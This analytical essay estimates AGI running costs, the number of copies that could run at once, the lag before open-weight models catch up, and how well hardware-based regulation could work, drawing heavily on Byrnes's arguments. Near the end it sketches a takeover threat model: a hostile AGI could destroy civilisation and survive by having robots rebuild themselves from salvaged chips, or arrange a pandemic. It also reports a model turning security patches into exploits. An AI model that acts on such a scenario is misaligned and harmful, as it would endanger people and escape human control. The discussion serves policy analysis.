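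According to Franzen, Anthropic's fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. A task therefore costs twice as much, and an hour of use at top speed costs five times as much, about $180.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes used a similar calculation in 2023 to argue against people who thought AGI would be too expensive to matter. Anyone could already rent eight A100 GPUs for under $10 an hour. He argued that these could run a von Neumann-level scientist even if he had underestimated the hardware needed tenfold, and he thought a scientist at that price would transform the world.

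### How many copies could run at once

A company that has an AGI can run as many copies as its chips will hold. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test of this capacity, which replays recorded coding sessions and adds agents until the system becomes too slow. The test allows for the agents' use of tools by including simulated pauses of up to five seconds after each tool call, with a median of about one second (Artificial Analysis, *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*).

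NVIDIA reports that each of its GB300 GPUs served 57.5 agents in this test and each older H200 served 1.4. The model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. Both results are for the slowest speed the test allows, which NVIDIA gives as 30 tokens per second and Artificial Analysis as 20. The next table scales these results up to 100,000 chips and adds Intel's server CPUs, which ran the somewhat smaller DeepSeek-R1 at 14.7 tokens per second with one user per pair of CPUs.

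| 100,000 chips | Copies at once | Tokens per second for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 GPUs | 5.75 million | at least 20 to 30 |
| H200 GPUs | 140,000 | at least 20 to 30 |
| Server CPUs | 50,000 | about 15 |

The CPUs look surprisingly good next to the H200s, but Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system itself, whereas NVIDIA's engineers tuned the GB300s. Quilici and colleagues also found that the H200 has too little memory to serve this model to many users. Compared with the GB300s, the CPUs host about a hundredth as many copies of the model and run them at perhaps half the speed.

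The number of copies each GPU can run depends heavily on how much input each copy has to process. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs could write with Kimi K2.6. If each copy writes 35 tokens per second, Epoch AI's totals come to about 168 copies per GPU for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, 50 for 25,000 and four for 128,000. The median request in Quilici and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek V4 had 88,000 tokens of input, which is closest to the longest of these cases. The figure of four is too pessimistic, however, because Epoch AI assumed that the chip processes every request from scratch, and real agents can reuse most of their input.

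These agents would also need sandboxes to run their code in. A company would need about 2,400 servers for 5.75 million sandboxes if it packed them as tightly as DeepSeek does, and over 270,000 if it reserved as much memory for each one as Amazon does.

If CPUs alone were enough, the total number of copies in the world might not rise much, because a pair of server CPUs can run only about one copy of a model this size. But the copies would be in many more places, since any business with a suitable server could run one without buying or renting an accelerator.

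### How fast prices fall

Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Its estimates of the yearly decline range from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the task. After a year, an hour of work at Fable 5.2's level would cost $4 at the slow end of that range and four cents at the fast end. The slow end seems a safer guide, because a cheap new model can match an old one on a benchmark without matching it in practical work.

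The price of the best model falls much more slowly, if at all. Anthropic's latest cut was 20%, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Epoch AI expects tokens from large models to become more expensive if current trends continue, because demand is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply them grows 3.4-fold, though it stresses that the demand figure is very uncertain. A newly built AGI might therefore be expensive for its first few months even if the same ability became cheap a year or two later.

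Falling token prices don't by themselves make CPUs more competitive. Prices have fallen partly because accelerators have improved, which doesn't help CPUs, and partly because models have become smaller and more efficient, which helps every kind of chip. For example, a model that needs a tenth of the memory may fit on a desktop for the first time.

### When leading abilities become downloadable

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long people outside the leading companies wait for a comparable model. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days between when the first closed model with an equal or better score went on public sale and when the open model's parameters became public. The gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

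Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer.

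Other measurements broadly agree. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *The state of open source AI* (2026), a report from Firefox maker Mozilla, estimates 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks models can complete. The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives four to seven months for slightly older models.

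If the pattern held, people could download something like the first AGI within about half a year of its release. It might not hold, because developers could choose to stop publishing these models or governments could forbid it. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

### Downloadable doesn't mean it runs at home

Most people who download a leading open model lack the hardware to run it. Quilici and colleagues report that Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, which is more than one server of Nvidia B200 GPUs has and far more than the 32 gigabytes on an RTX 5090 gaming card. A large CPU server can hold the model, so a university department or a small company could run it, though a household probably could not.

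Home computers run smaller models, which take longer to catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card that cost under $2,500, matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. As of late 2026, this was still its most recent measurement for consumer hardware. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

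It may also have grown since then. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicts that a model running on one RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, in roughly 18 months. Open models trail closed ones by about four months, so the total lag between the leading companies and a gaming PC would be nearly two years. This is one speaker's forecast, and it requires a model less than a tenth of GLM-5.2's size to match it. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which take up 372 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

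Some of the models that fit on a gaming GPU also run tolerably on an ordinary CPU. Epoch AI's data include a Qwen model from July 2025 that scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point more than OpenAI's o1, a leading model from December 2024. The Qwen model is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, but it uses only about 3 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, a desktop CPU that reads 50 gigabytes per second from memory could produce at most 33 tokens per second, and fewer in practice, especially with long inputs. So the abilities of small mixture-of-experts models can become available on CPUs almost as soon as on gaming GPUs.

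### Rules that depend on scarce hardware

Governments have tried to control AI partly through its hardware. Export controls, such as American limits on chip sales to China, depend on accelerators being hard to make and easy to identify. Nvidia, Google and Amazon account for most of the world's AI computing capacity, so officials have only a few companies to watch. They couldn't restrict ordinary server CPUs in the same way without disrupting banks, hospitals and most websites.

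The chip controls have probably limited how much computing power China can put in one place, though not by enough to leave its developers far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that trailed the leaders by only three months, is Chinese. The controls also can't stop anyone from downloading a finished model. They can only limit how many copies people run and how fast each one runs.

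Other rules count computation instead of chips. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier for a frontier run, reaching that threshold in three months would take about 3,200 H100s, or 42,000 server CPUs drawing 21 megawatts. A developer that switched to CPUs would still be covered, since an operation counts the same on any chip, but a violation would be harder to detect because a hall full of CPUs looks like any other data centre.

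A more efficient training method would undermine such thresholds more than a different chip would. The earlier brain-based estimate for training an AGI, 6 × 10²² FLOP, is about 170 times below the European threshold. If this estimate were right, the threshold would apply to large chatbots but not to the AGI.

### Byrnes on AGI and gaming PCs

Byrnes thinks hardware rules would fail if AGI could run on a gaming PC. Some people hope that regulation, monitoring and self-interest will together stop anyone from ever building a dangerous AGI. Byrnes finds this outcome more plausible if such a system needs thousands of high-end GPUs in one place. Around 130,000 RTX 4090 cards had been sold by January 2023, apparently mostly to individuals. If one card were enough to run AGI, he thinks AGI would be "abundant and ungovernable" unless governments watched everybody's computers.

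For the same reason, he doesn't much care whether AGI could also run on weaker hardware, such as a home computer from 1995. Gaming GPUs are already too common to control. On this view, whether AGI needs parallel chips matters less for regulation than whether it needs many of them. The type of chip still matters somewhat, because a government could conceivably, if intrusively, register every powerful gaming card but could hardly register every laptop.

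He thinks controlling only the training wouldn't solve the problem either. Even if only a few closely watched companies could train an AGI from scratch, he expects the finished parameters to end up on the dark web eventually. People could then fine-tune the stolen model for their own purposes with far less computation than it took to create.

Byrnes considers two objections. One is that larger systems will always be more capable, so a careless person's AGI on a gaming PC would face much stronger ones belonging to (hopefully) responsible organisations. He replies that the ability to do great harm depends on how capable an AGI is in absolute terms. One or a few AGIs able to do original science could probably arrange a new pandemic, he argues, however clever the AGIs in data centres were. The organisations that own the stronger systems might fail to coordinate, might find defence harder than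 attack, or might not even try. He compares this with the failure of capable people and institutions to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

Cybersecurity offers a small test of this exchange. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Better closed models didn't prevent that, as Byrnes would predict. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also lists polls from June and September that found no detectable rise in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents. It isn't clear from the polls whether defenders used the stronger models well or whether few people had tried such attacks. Software makers can also patch a flaw within days, faster than anyone can protect people against a new virus.

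The other objection is that only the very first AGIs matter. On this view, they will be so inefficient that they barely run on the world's largest cluster, and by the time anyone can shrink them, people will have friendly AGIs to advise them. Byrnes replies that a small group might find a more efficient method, as described earlier. He adds that the prospect of AI advisers is no excuse for ignoring what comes afterwards. That seems right, but the objection still has some merit for policy. If the first AGI resembles today's models, hardware rules could work while only a few companies can run it. The lags measured so far suggest that this period would last between a few months and two years.

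Byrnes also connects the hardware question to whether an AGI could survive without people. A hostile system that destroyed civilisation would lose the factories that make its chips. He suggests that if one salvaged chip could control a robot, that robot could build a second from scrap, and the two could build more. If each robot needed a data centre with 10,000 high-end GPUs, this would not work, and the AGI would have a strong reason to keep people alive.

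### Compute overhang

"Compute overhang" means the world already has more chips than a new AI method needs, so the method can spread as soon as somebody finds it. People would have years to prepare for an AGI that needed new factories, but the only delays for one that runs on existing machines would be copying the software and persuading the owners to switch.

The existing stock of AI chips is large. By Epoch AI's estimates, the GB200 and GB300 GPUs installed at the end of 2025 could run between 14 million and 570 million copies of a model like Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second, depending on the length of the input. The numbers would be similar for an AGI that needed about as much computation as the brain may use. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. If memory weren't a limit, these could run 1.7 million copies at human speed by Carlsmith's best guess, or 17 million by Byrnes's.

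Most of these chips are already serving paying customers or running training jobs, so an AGI would have to displace other work. This would slow its spread only slightly if it earned more than the work it replaced. Its inventors would also not need to own the chips, since Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing capacity is outside the leading laboratories.

One argument for building AGI sooner rests on the overhang. Byrnes quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2023 that the transition would probably be slower if AGI came early, because fewer chips would be available to run it. If growth continued at 3.3 times a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2022, a two-year delay would mean almost 11 times as many chips when the method appeared. But a delay might reduce that growth, because companies buy chips partly in the hope of building AGI.

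Byrnes gives very little weight to Altman's argument for hurrying. If one gaming GPU is enough to run an AGI, the world passed the point of a dangerous overhang long ago, and hurrying would no longer avoid it. The argument is stronger if AGI needs a large cluster for every few thousand copies, because each year of chip production then adds a meaningful number of copies.

An AGI that ran well on CPUs would have the largest overhang, since nearly every existing computer could help run it. For a model like today's, the extra computers would add relatively few copies, most of them slow. But with a new method that needed only modest memory and arithmetic, even an old office server might run a copy at a useful speed.
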